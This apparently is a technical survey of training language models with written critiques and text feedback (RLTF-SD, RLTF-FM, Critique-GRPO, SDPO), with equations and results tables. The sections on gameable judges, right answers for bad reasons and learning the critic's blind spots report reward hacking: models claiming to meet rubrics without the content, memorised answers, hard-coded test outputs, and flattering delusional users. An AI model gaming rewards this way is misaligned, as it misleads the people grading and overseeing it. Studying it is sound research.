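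A 2026 conference version, *Bootstrapping Language and Numerical Feedback for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, reports consistent gains over GRPO on programming as well. The evidence supports a modest benefit from using language to guide exploration, but it also shows that text can hurt performance when the model hasn't learned to use it.

### Judges that can be gamed

A judge that reads whole answers can be influenced by the claims in them. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter judge scored answers to science questions against rubrics. One model first learned to imitate answers that a teacher had written to satisfy the rubrics. During reinforcement learning, its answers increasingly included claims that they met the requirements, without the required content. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for language about the rubric or their own quality.

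The judge then regraded the flagged responses, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A model that had started with on-policy distillation rarely used this kind of language, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The judge's scores therefore depended heavily on its instructions and on the policy's habits before reinforcement learning began.

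*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that compressing complicated preferences into one number encourages reward hacking, because the policy learns to produce whatever surface features survive the compression. This suggests that full critiques might be harder to game than scores. The rubric experiment can't test that idea, because its judge also reduced each answer to a score for training.

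### Right answers for bad reasons

A critique can flag an answer that passed for bad reasons, but only if its author knows something that the grader doesn't check. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that pass-or-fail training records can't reveal such errors on their own. Suppose a grader accepts exactly the same answers in two cases, but all of them are correct in one case and some are wrong in the other. The grades are identical, so the rollouts, updates and resulting models have the same probability distributions. Any test based on those records would therefore flag errors equally often in both cases. Independent checks of some accepted answers would help, unlike more grades from the same grader.

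In mathematics, reading the reasoning can provide such a check. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final-answer grades. Some of its solutions went through invalid steps and then suddenly stated the correct result. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised some of these answers. When they made it answer immediately, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with these "miracle steps", compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of unsound solution.

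The researchers then trained a model using a judge that read each solution against a rubric for that problem. With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the model produced at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution for 62.6% of problems, compared with 26.7% under final-answer grading. Miracle steps became 71% less common. This is good evidence that a judge can detect faults that an answer key misses, but not that the model needs to read a critique, because it received the judge's assessment as a score.

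Better tests can also catch some shortcuts without any critique. *X-Coder* reports a manual check of 700 programs, of which 60 contained a hacking pattern, usually memorised sample inputs and outputs. Of these, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct general solution.

### Does text feedback reduce reward hacking?

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether training a model's weights on written critiques reduces reward hacking. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) provides the closest evidence, but it changed a model's instructions instead of its weights. It used GEPA, a method in which one language model reads another's rollouts and scores, then rewrites the other model's instructions to earn a higher reward.

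The rewards were deliberately flawed. In one task, the reward favoured agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI. In another, the model had to list possible flaws in its own answer, and honest self-criticism could lower its score.

GEPA generally learned to exploit these rewards, so learning through language did not prevent hacking. But its rewritten instructions usually spelled out the exploit, for example by telling the model to agree with trusting users. Exploits were mentioned less consistently in the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. When another language model removed the instructions that encouraged hacking, hacking decreased and performance on the intended task improved.

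These experiments are only indirect evidence about critiques, because GEPA learned mainly from numerical scores. In most runs, it was also explicitly told to look for exploits. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits simple enough to need no written reasoning, which favored detecting them in the instructions rather than in the reasoning. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions matched the reward from reinforcement learning. Developers who train the weights on critiques would also lose this approach's main safety benefit, the ability to remove a bad lesson by deleting a sentence.

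## How can a model learn from its own corrected second attempts?

A model that fails at a task can often succeed after reading a critique. A developer can then train the model to produce the corrected answer from the original prompt, without the critique. If this works, the model gives the better answer the first time.

### Fine-tuning on revised summaries

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tried this with feedback from people. Their method has four steps:

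1. A version of GPT-3 summarises a Reddit post.
2. An annotator describes the summary's most important flaw.
3. The model writes five revisions based on that comment, and a language model picks the one that seems to incorporate it best.
4. Fine-tuning teaches GPT-3 to write the chosen revision given only the post.

The researchers collected feedback on 5,000 summaries, and the trained model kept improving as they used more of the feedback. It matched or outperformed a model fine-tuned on summaries the annotators had written themselves. The researchers then sampled 64 summaries per post from the trained model and used a reward model to choose the best. Evaluators preferred the chosen summary to a human-written one 50.8% of the time.

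Larger models were much better at using feedback. In a simpler test, Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence without changing the rest. The 175-billion-parameter model got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter model 8.2%, and the smaller ones less than 2%. Picking the best revision was also hard. The language model's choice beat a random revision in 56% of comparisons, while the longest revision did so in 65%.

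Like other fine-tuning on selected outputs, this method does nothing to make bad answers less likely.

### Better second attempts, unchanged first attempts

Song and colleagues brought the idea into reinforcement learning with a setting called reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF). The policy attempts a problem, receives a critic's comments, and tries again. A grader scores both attempts. Because the critic is available only during training, the pass rate of the first attempt is the one that matters.

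The obvious approach, running GRPO on the whole conversation and rewarding both attempts, lets the policy increase its reward by getting better at responding to critiques, which doesn't help once the critic is removed. The policy could also ignore the critiques altogether, and the training objective would still be well defined if meaningless text replaced them.

Song and colleagues tested this on Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. Training on whole conversations raised accuracy on second attempts from 11.9% to 63.6%. Accuracy on first attempts reached only 35.2%, slightly below the 37.3% from ordinary GRPO without critiques.

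They conclude that this kind of training does little for first attempts, but their results include a large exception. On Binary Matrix, where the model must find the distance from each cell in a grid to the nearest zero, ordinary GRPO reached 12.5% on first attempts, while GRPO on whole conversations reached 95.0%.

### The RLTF-SD update

Their proposed solution is RLTF-SD, where SD stands for self-distillation. The policy that has read a critique teaches the policy that hasn't. For each problem:

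1. The policy makes eight attempts.
2. The critic reads each attempt and writes a critique of up to 200 words. Its prompt contains the problem and the attempt, but no answer key.
3. The policy reads the problem, its attempt and the critique, and writes a new solution.
4. The grader scores both attempts.
5. The algorithm changes the probability of the second attempt given only the original problem.

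In step 3, the prompt tells the policy to write a fresh solution that doesn't mention the critique or the earlier attempt. Without that instruction, step 5 could teach the model to open its first answers with remarks about a critique it never received.

Let x be the original prompt, x′ the longer prompt that includes the first attempt and the critique, and y′ the second attempt. The update is

(R(y′) − b) × ∇ log π(y′ | x)

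where R is the reward and b is a baseline. The policy wrote y′ after reading x′, but the gradient uses its probability given x. Song and colleagues combine this with a small amount of ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts, so the policy also gets better at using critiques.

Two choices remain: what to use as the baseline, and how to deal with the mismatch between x and x′.

### Which attempts should set the baseline?

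GRPO would normally compare each second attempt's reward with the mean reward of all the second attempts. Suppose one of the eight first attempts passes and all eight second attempts pass. The second-attempt mean is 1, so every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. The policy learns nothing from this part of the update, even though it produced eight correct solutions to a problem it usually fails.

RLTF-SD sets b to the mean reward of the first attempts. In the same example, b is 1/8, so each second attempt gets an advantage of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

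| First attempts correct | Second attempts correct | Advantage with second-attempt mean (correct / wrong) | Advantage with first-attempt mean (correct / wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 / none | +1 / none |
| 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 / none | +0.875 / none |
| 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
| 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 / none | +0.125 / none |
| 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 / none | 0 / none |

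When the first-attempt mean is the baseline, updates shrink as the policy learns to solve the problem unaided. Using the second-attempt mean instead makes training worse as the critic improves, because groups in which every second attempt passes produce no update. If second attempts pass 95% of the time, all eight will pass in about 66% of groups.

Another option is to subtract the first attempt's reward from the reward of the second attempt that revises it. The advantage is then zero whenever both pass, so training ignores a correct solution that could still be useful. This baseline is also usually noisier than the group mean, because it relies on one grade instead of eight.

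### Why exact reweighting fails

The second attempts are off-policy data for the original prompt, because the policy wrote them with a critique in view. The probability-ratio correction for stale rollouts, called importance weighting, applies here too, with the weight

w = π(y′ | x) / π(y′ | x′)

In the average over second attempts, each y′ appears with probability π(y′ | x′). Multiplying by w cancels that probability and puts π(y′ | x) in its place:

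Σ π(y′ | x′) × w × R(y′) × ∇ log π(y′ | x) = Σ π(y′ | x) × R(y′) × ∇ log π(y′ | x)

The right-hand side is the ordinary policy gradient for first attempts, so in theory the policy can learn from second attempts and still optimise exactly the first-attempt objective. The first-attempt mean is also a valid baseline under this correction, because it is fixed before the policy writes any second attempt.

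In practice the weights are unusable, because w for a whole rollout is a product of one ratio per token. On AIME 2024, Song and colleagues found that a token's two log-probabilities differed by 0.13 on average, a factor of about 1.14. Over a whole rollout, the average difference was 142, a factor of about 10⁶². The weights must average 1, so nearly all of them are close to zero, and the average depends on a few enormous ones that a training run would never sample.

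Song and colleagues tried two ways of limiting the weights w, including the one used in PPO, and both made training unstable. Removing the weights worked better, so the RLTF-SD update omits them.

This biases the update, so it no longer follows the gradient of the first-attempt pass rate. When all the second attempts pass, the update amounts to fine-tuning on them, scaled by the share of first attempts that failed. Scheurer and colleagues did something close to this. They also derived their method with importance weights and then assumed that the probabilities they couldn't calculate were constant.

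The baseline still makes a difference. Song and colleagues found that RLTF-SD did better than fine-tuning on only the correct second attempts, both on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics.

### Results on puzzles, mathematics and writing

The policy in these experiments was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the critic was Qwen3-235B, which has about 29 times as many parameters. First attempts that passed usually got no revision. The table shows results for first attempts, made without a critique. It includes a second method from the same work, RLTF-FM, which trains the policy to predict the critique. It also includes Feedback Descent, which here revises only the prompt. DAPO and DeepMath are sets of training problems.

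| Test | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO on whole conversations | Feedback Descent | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 5.5% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 0.5% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 3.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 41.5% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
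| AIME 2024, trained on DAPO | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 42.4% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024, trained on DeepMath | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.4% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench stories (out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.25 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 5.30 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

RLTF-SD more than doubled GRPO's accuracy on Knights and Knaves and on Shortest Path, where the model has to find a route through a grid. On Shortest Path, the model trained with GRPO kept answering "infeasible" regardless of the grid, and a grade of 0 contained no information about a better answer. A critique could point out a legal move that the model had missed.

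The gains in mathematics were much smaller. RLTF-SD beat ordinary GRPO on MATH500 by 2.2 points after training on DAPO and by 4.0 after training on DeepMath. The AIME gains of 3.0 and 1.6 points each correspond to less than one problem out of 30. In writing, RLTF-SD scored well above GRPO on stories, and some of the improvement carried over to WritingBench, which covers many kinds of writing the model was not trained on. Language models judged both writing tests, so these scores depend on the judges' preferences.

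Song and colleagues suggest that feedback helps most when the training and test tasks are alike. The puzzles fit this, since one program generates both sets and a lesson from one puzzle applies directly to the next. Their results for second attempts, which had a critique to work from, show how much of the critic's help the model had absorbed:

| Test | Untrained, first → second attempt | After RLTF-SD, first → second attempt |
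| --- | --- | --- |
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% → 11.9% | 80.2% → 89.6% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% → 3.4% | 83.0% → 89.2% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6% → 58.3% | 54.8% → 72.5% |
| AIME 2024, trained on DAPO | 2.5% → 4.2% | 8.8% → 18.5% |

On MATH500, a critique raised the model's score by 21 points before training and by 18 points afterwards. The model got better at mathematics but had not learned to do without the critic. On the two puzzles, a critique raised the trained model's score by only 6 to 9 points. Critiques had hardly helped before training, so the model must have learned to use them during training.

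RLTF-SD also uses more compute per problem than ordinary GRPO, with up to sixteen attempts and eight critiques instead of eight attempts. GRPO on whole conversations is closer to it in compute, and RLTF-SD beat it on every test, though by only 2.6 points on Binary Matrix.

### How much comes from the critic?

To check whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with "Your previous answer was correct" or "Your previous answer was incorrect", which adds nothing to the grade. RLTF-SD then did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, on first and second attempts. So part of the gain comes from the explanation in the critique, rather than from the second try alone.

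But a critique from a much stronger model can contain the solution. In one of Song and colleagues' Shortest Path examples, the policy had said that the grid had no valid path. The critique listed every cell on a correct path from start to finish, and the policy's second attempt followed it. In a mathematics example, the policy had set up the problem correctly but added two numbers wrongly. The critique gave the correct sum, which was the final answer.

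In cases like these, RLTF-SD is a form of distillation from a stronger model. The policy rewrites the critic's solution in its own words and trains on the result. This may be a good way to distil, because the text stays closer to what the policy would write unaided. But it weakens the claim that critiques can replace demonstrations and take less work to produce, at least when the critic has to solve the problem to write a critique.

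In a third example, from Knights and Knaves, the critique pointed out circular reasoning and suggested testing assumptions with truth tables, without revealing the answer. In its second attempt, the model discussed the value of truth tables and contradictions at length but never worked through one, then gave the correct answer. Because the grader checks only the answer, training would also reinforce the empty reasoning.

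Song and colleagues used the same critic throughout and don't report running RLTF-SD with a weaker critic or with the policy as its own critic. They also don't compare RLTF-SD with distilling Qwen3-235B's solutions into the policy. Either experiment would help separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of access to a stronger model.

### Revising only when every attempt fails

*Critique-GRPO* describes a similar method and offers some evidence about weaker critics. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Base still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions, and increasing the number of training problems from 4,000 to 32,000 hardly improved its results. The researchers then asked the model to revise its failed solutions to these questions, with three kinds of feedback.

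| Feedback on the failed solution | Share of these questions corrected |
| --- | --- |
| "The generated solution is incorrect" | 7.1% |
| The same, plus the correct answer | 6.9% |
| A step-by-step critique written by a model | 55.4% |

As in the experiment by Song and colleagues, a bare verdict was of little use. Surprisingly, so was the correct answer.

The researchers explain the value of a critique with an idealised search problem. Suppose a solution has 10 steps with 5 options at each. A policy that learns only whether the whole solution is right may have to search 5¹⁰ (almost 10 million) combinations. If a critique identifies the first wrong step, the policy can fix one step at a time and needs at most about 50 tries. If the critique also supplies the right option, the policy needs about 10. Real critiques are less reliable, and real solutions don't divide neatly into steps.

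The training method saves compute by generating revisions only when every first attempt has failed, which is when GRPO would provide no training signal. It adds a few of the revisions to the group, choosing correct ones where possible, and subtracts the enlarged group's mean reward from each reward to get the advantage. One correct revision added to seven failed attempts therefore gets an advantage of +0.875.

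To handle the change of prompt, *Critique-GRPO* replaces the importance weight for each token of a revision with

p / (p + γ)

where p is the token's current probability given the original prompt and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Differentiating this shows that each token's ∇ log p gets a weight of γp/(p + γ)². With γ = 0.1, the weight is 0.25 for a token with probability 0.1, but only 0.09 for one with probability 0.9 and about 0.01 for one with probability 0.001. Training therefore concentrates on tokens that are unfamiliar but not wildly implausible, and no single token can dominate the update.

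On Qwen3-8B, the method beat GRPO by about 4.5 points, averaged over eight reasoning benchmarks. In a separate test, the model wrote its own critiques and reached 66.7% on AIME 2024, 16.7 points above GRPO. That suggests a stronger critic isn't always necessary, but the evidence is limited because a 16.7-point difference on AIME is five problems.

### Starting from part of the solution

Some problems are too hard for a critique of a failed attempt to help. In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) helped the model more directly by giving it the opening of a correct solution. They took 595 competition problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts. For each problem, they added the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of a reference solution to the prompt, choosing the shortest portion that led to at least one success in eight attempts.

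The policy then generates attempts with this help in its prompt, but the update applies to the original problem without the help. Unlike Song and colleagues, Agrawal and colleagues keep the importance weights, which are each token's probability without the help divided by its probability with it.

Agrawal and colleagues calculate the average weights that an exact version of this correction would give. If the policy passes with probability p on its own and q with help, successful rollouts get an average weight of p/q and failed ones get (1 − p)/(1 − q). With p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, these weights are 0.02 and 1.98. The researchers consider this a sensible way to assign credit, because a success that depended on the help is rewarded little, while a failure in spite of the help is penalized more.

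The help makes successes 50 times more common, but the exact weights make each one count a fiftieth as much, so the total push toward correct solutions is no greater than before. The actual method avoids this problem by correcting each token separately and never multiplying the ratios together. Like RLTF-SD, it uses a biased update.

| Model | GRPO | Best of three rival methods that also give help | Off-Context GRPO |
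| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.5% | 24.0% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.6% | 17.9% | 19.4% |

These are average accuracies on three sets of mathematics problems, with no help at test time. The three rival methods train the policy to answer the prompt that includes the help and rely on the skill carrying over to the original prompt. With the two smaller models, two of these methods scored lower than ordinary GRPO. The results for those models come from single runs, so differences of about a point may be noise.

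Agrawal and colleagues also tried removing the importance weights, and training collapsed, whereas Song and colleagues had found training most stable without them. The baselines may explain the difference. RLTF-SD uses the mean reward of first attempts as its baseline, which is close to zero on a hard problem, so a failed second attempt gets almost no penalty. Off-Context GRPO compares assisted attempts with each other, so if half of them pass, every failure gets an advantage of −0.5, or −1 after dividing by the standard deviation. Repeatedly lowering the probability of text that the policy was already unlikely to write can destabilise training, and the weights may limit this effect. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The two experiments also used different kinds of help, and a long extract from a reference solution changes the policy's output more than a short critique does.

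The benefit of feedback may depend on who writes it. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the solution openings with self-correction feedback, the 7-billion-parameter model gained half a point or less over GRPO on each of five benchmarks. With hints that could draw on the reference solution, it gained 1.4 points on average. *Critique-GRPO* reports a large gain from self-critique on AIME, but Agrawal and colleagues used problems that the model had failed 64 times in a row.

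### Feedback from the wrong customer

Chen and colleagues used the same basic method to train their recommendation system with simulated customer reviews. The policy has 3 billion parameters, the simulator has 30 billion, and the policy makes up to eight initial suggestions at a time. In training, they compared the original and revised suggestions in one group and treated all of them as answers to the original prompt. For the revised suggestions, they used the same p/(p + γ) formula as *Critique-GRPO*.

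The table shows how often the system's top ten suggestions included the item the customer chose next. Both versions started from the same fine-tuned model.

| Amazon category | Reinforcement learning without reviews | With simulated reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mobile phones and accessories | 4.77% | 5.25% |
| Baby products | 2.47% | 2.79% |
| Books | 5.87% | 6.23% |

The improvements are small in absolute terms, but customers had thousands of items to choose from. On the phone data, Chen and colleagues gave both versions the same number of suggestions to learn from, so extra sampling can't explain the difference there. Training with reviews took 1.47 times as long in total, though the version without reviews needed about 1.9 times as many steps to reach the same reward.

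They also ran a control that the RLTF-SD experiments lack. Some policies received a review of the right item written for a randomly chosen customer. These reviews were as long and fluent as the real ones but described someone else's tastes. Policies given these reviews made worse recommendations than policies given none. Replacing the reviews with "I like it" or "I do not like it" gave about the same results as leaving them out.

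The benefit therefore came from information in the reviews about that particular customer. The simulator also had access to other customers' opinions of each item, which the policy's prompt did not include. As with the 235-billion-parameter critic, part of what the policy learned from feedback was information it could not get otherwise.

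## Can a model learn by predicting the critique?

RLTF-SD trains on the answer that a critique leads to and discards the critique's text. A second method from Song and colleagues, RLTF-FM (feedback modelling), trains on that text. The policy learns to predict the critique from the problem and its own attempt. RLTF-FM improved first attempts more than RLTF-SD did on the puzzles and MATH500, but less on writing. The basic idea, known as forward prediction, dates back to 2016, when researchers tried it on dialogue systems.

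### The combined objective

As in RLTF-SD, the policy attempts a problem x, the critic comments on the attempt y, and the policy tries again. Training then maximises

J − λ × L

J is the expected total reward of the two attempts, the same quantity that GRPO on whole conversations maximises. L is the average critique-prediction loss, which for one critique is

−Σ log π(critique token | x, y, earlier critique tokens)

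The policy's prompt for this part also includes an instruction to write a critique. The loss is low when the policy assigns high probability to the critic's actual words. The constant λ sets how much prediction counts relative to reward, and Song and colleagues set it to 0.2.

The second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the critique. It treats the attempt y as fixed, so it changes only how the policy predicts critiques of that attempt. Otherwise the policy could reduce the loss by writing attempts whose critiques are easy to predict, such as blank answers, which would get nearly the same critique every time.

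### A gradient from a failed attempt

In the earlier Shortest Path example, the policy wrongly claimed that it could not move down from the second cell of the top row. Suppose all eight attempts make this mistake. GRPO then makes no update, and neither does RLTF-SD if the eight second attempts also fail.

The critic's comment on the real attempt included the words "moving down to (1,1) is valid", although the policy had treated that cell as blocked. The table uses invented probabilities to show how three words from such a critique could affect training. The network gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gave that token.

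| Word to predict | Policy's probability | Loss in bits | Push on the word's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to", after "moving down" | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| "incorrect", in the verdict | 0.40 | 1.3 | 0.60 |
| "valid", after "(1,1) is" | 0.10 | 3.3 | 0.90 |

The largest push is on the word that contradicts the policy's mistake. This signal is available even though no attempt passed.

### Why would this improve answers?

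The prediction loss does not reward correct answers, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit is not obvious in advance. Any benefit has to come from the weights shared between predicting critiques and producing answers. To predict that a critic will object to a move, the network has to determine whether the move is legal, and the same ability is useful for choosing a move.

A simpler explanation is that some critiques contain the solution, as in the Shortest Path example. To the extent that they do, RLTF-FM is off-policy distillation from a much larger model, with critiques as the transcripts. Testing RLTF-FM on critiques with the solutions removed would show how much this matters.

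Training a model to predict critiques without a reward can raise or lower its accuracy. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training only on GPT-4o's critiques of flawed answers beat ordinary fine-tuning by 4–10% across six mathematics benchmarks. But *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same method, using brief, general feedback from the smaller GPT-5-nano, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 27.0% to 9.1%. This suggests that the critiques have to be detailed. RLTF-FM may also be less prone to this drop because it keeps training the policy to answer problems while it learns to predict critiques.

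### Directions that rewards miss

Song and colleagues offer a theory of why critiques help, based on the model's representation, which is the list of numbers the network computes from a prompt and a response. Training can change how the network computes these numbers in many directions, and they analyze which of these directions each training signal can push it in.

Sparse rewards make the gradient noisy, so estimating it takes at least about 1/(pass rate) rollouts. According to the theory, a second problem would remain even with unlimited rollouts. With raw rewards, only passing attempts contribute to the gradient. Suppose the policy passes only on grids that have no path. Those passes push it to write "infeasible" more often, but they hardly affect the parts of the representation needed to trace a path.

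The theory calls a direction low-signal if the average squared push from passing attempts is below a threshold η. At the start of training, the reward gradient along these directions is at most

pass rate × √η

With a pass rate of 0.01 and η = 0.01, this is only 0.001.

Critiques can push in these neglected directions. After T updates on critiques alone, the expected squared distance moved along them is

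ρ²λ² × (T × V + T² × M²)

Here ρ is the step size, M is the size of the average push from a critique, and V is the total variance of the pushes. Consistent pushes add up, so their contribution grows with the square of T, while the contribution of random pushes grows only with T because they partly cancel. If M is 0.5 and V is 4, the consistent contribution exceeds the random one after more than 16 updates.

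This result shows that critiques move the representation, but the movement may not be an improvement. Song and colleagues say they don't prove that reward increases. If the policy already predicted the critic's probabilities perfectly, M would be zero but V might not be, so the representation could keep moving at random.

The proof also relies on several simplifications:

| Assumption | Actual training |
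| --- | --- |
| All rollouts come from the starting policy. | The policy generates new rollouts as it changes. |
| The policy is log-linear: it gives each complete response one score, a weighted sum of the numbers in its representation, and the response's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. | A network with many layers chooses one token at a time. |
| Each critique is a single item from a fixed set. | The critic writes free text. |
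| Critiques vary enough to push in every low-signal direction, and they differ systematically from what the policy predicts. | This depends on the critic. One that always advised checking the arithmetic would not provide enough variety. |

The first assumption is reasonable only for early training, before the policy has changed much. The last assumption is the most important, but the theory includes no measurement of it. The theory therefore gives a plausible reason why critiques could help a policy that rarely succeeds, but no estimate of how large the gains should be.

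### Using self-criticism after training

A model that has learned to predict critiques can also write them, so when in use it can criticise and revise its own answers without an external critic. Song and colleagues tested this on MATH500 and Knights and Knaves, with up to five rounds of self-generated feedback.

They compared RLTF-FM with GRPO on whole conversations and with a version of GRPO that also rewarded useful self-criticism. In that version, the policy criticised its first attempt and then revised it. If the revision passed, the words of the critique received a positive advantage, unless every revision in the group passed.

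In mathematics, rewarding self-criticism made little difference to how much the model improved over the rounds. Adding the critique-prediction loss to the same training produced a significant further improvement. One likely reason is credit assignment. When a revision fails, its grade doesn't show whether the critique was wrong or the model failed to follow a good one, whereas predicting an external critique gives the model a target for every word.

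The gains from self-criticism levelled off after a few rounds. RLTF-FM made the gains larger but did not delay the plateau. The model receives no new information about the problem between rounds, so it can keep missing the same mistake. Each round also uses more compute, and the test does not compare self-criticism with using that compute to generate several independent answers and choose the most common one.

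RLTF-FM also improved the policy's use of real critiques. After training on DAPO, its second attempts on MATH500 passed 77.1% of the time with the external critic's help, compared with 72.5% for RLTF-SD and 69.2% for GRPO on whole conversations.

### Predicting an answer from its feedback

Luo and colleagues reverse the prediction by training a feedback-conditional policy to produce an answer given the problem and the feedback that the answer received. Users can then ask for a good answer by putting favourable feedback in the prompt, such as a comment that the reasoning is clear and the conclusion is correct.

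In theory, this changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability ∝ original probability × probability of receiving that feedback

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, and a reviewer gives the favourable comment to 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 24% of all answers are correct and receive the comment, and 7% are wrong and receive it. A policy that had learned this relationship exactly would answer correctly 24/31, or about 77%, of the time when given that comment.

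The policy first trains on a fixed collection of answers and feedback. In a second stage, it generates answers to prompts containing favourable feedback, GPT-5-nano writes new feedback on those answers, and the policy trains on the new pairs. The first stage raised average accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks from 27.0% to 28.8%, and the second raised it to 38.7%. GRPO, using numerical scores from GPT-5-nano, reached 38.4%.

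The result is close to a tie, and the method still used some grades. Luo and colleagues selected one correct and one incorrect answer per problem for the first stage, and used the judge's scores to identify favourable feedback. In a separate test on MATH500, they showed that the policy responds to the feedback in its prompt. Its accuracy was 68.5% with a favourable comment and 17.1% with a harshly negative one.

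Asking for a particular quality can also create a feedback loop. When the favourable comments included praise for conciseness, the policy wrote shorter answers, received more such praise, and trained on the result. Its answers kept getting shorter, and training became unstable. Removing comments about length fixed the problem.

### Predicting what the environment will return

An agent can learn in a similar way from the responses to its actions, without a critic or a reward. For example, if it enters an invalid date on a flight-booking site, the site returns an error message, and the agent can learn to predict that message.

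*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from expert demonstrations. At each step of a demonstration, the model proposed alternative actions, and the researchers recorded what happened when it took them. The model first learned to predict these outcomes, then to imitate the expert. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 41.8% with imitation alone to 60.2%, with the same number of training steps.

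That was the largest gain among 24 combinations of model and task. All 24 improved, with a median gain of about 4 points. On the three tasks where Zhang and colleagues continued training with GRPO, models that had learned to predict outcomes also ended with higher scores than those that had only imitated experts.

Better prediction doesn't always lead to better actions, however. Meta trained its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, described in *CWM* (2025), on records of how each line of a Python program changes the program's variables. In an experiment with 8-billion-parameter models, adding these records raised accuracy at predicting a program's output from 44.6% to 73.9%. But the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems, went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

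Adding records of agents working on code raised the SWE-bench score to 22.1%. The model trained on both the agents' actions and the computer's responses in these records. The gain could therefore have come from imitating the actions of larger models as well as from predicting responses.

*EnvRL* (2026) describes the closest equivalent of RLTF-FM for agents. It trains an agent on reward and on predicting the environment at the same time, gradually reducing the weight on prediction, and reports consistent gains. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) points out that these prediction targets consist of whatever the environment reveals, which may be largely irrelevant to the agent's next decision, as with much of the content on a web page. Having the agent write its own prediction targets did better by up to 6.3 percentage points.

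### Learning the critic's style and blind spots

Critiques also contain irrelevant detail. In the RLTF-FM experiments, the critic's instructions required each critique to end with one of two fixed sentences stating whether the attempt was correct. The policy can soon predict every word of that sentence except the verdict, and the predictable words then have little effect on training. Unpredictable wording is a more lasting problem, because a critic might call the same mistake a "slip" or an "error", and the loss keeps training the policy to predict which word will appear.

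The policy also learns what the critic overlooks. If the critic never objects to an unsupported step in a proof, the most accurate prediction is that it won't object next time. A policy that criticises its own work would then miss the same fault.

The policy could also learn to avoid criticism without fixing the underlying problem. The prediction loss doesn't encourage this directly, because it treats the attempt as fixed. But the policy also trains on reward, and it could use what it has learned about the critic to earn a higher one. In the mathematics experiments, the reward came from checking the final answer, so hiding a bad step from the critic would not have raised it. The risk is greater in writing, where the score comes from a language model that may miss the same flaws as the critic. Song and colleagues warn that real feedback may be noisy or subjective and will probably need filtering,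 but they did not test whether predicting critiques makes a policy better at evading them.

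## How can feedback be turned into a signal for every token?

Besides training on corrected answers or on the critique itself, a developer can use feedback to find the mistakes in the original attempt. The model processes that attempt again with the feedback in its prompt, which changes the probability it assigns to each token it wrote. Training then teaches the model to assign the new probabilities when its prompt contains only the problem.

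Hübotter and colleagues call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It works like on-policy distillation, except that the teacher is the same model with feedback in its prompt, so SDPO doesn't need a stronger model.

### Rescoring an attempt

One training step works as follows:

1. The policy makes several attempts at a problem, usually eight.
2. A program checks each attempt and returns feedback, such as an error message or a list of failed tests.
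3. The software builds a second prompt from the problem, the feedback and an instruction to solve the problem correctly. If another attempt in the group passed, this prompt includes it as a sample solution.
4. The model processes the second prompt followed by its original attempt, as though it were giving the same answer again. This produces a new set of next-token probabilities at every position.
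5. The update moves the policy's original probabilities toward the new ones.

As in on-policy distillation, the teacher writes nothing, so step 4 adds little time.

The loss for one attempt is

Σ KL( π(· | x, earlier tokens) ‖ π(· | x, f, earlier tokens) )

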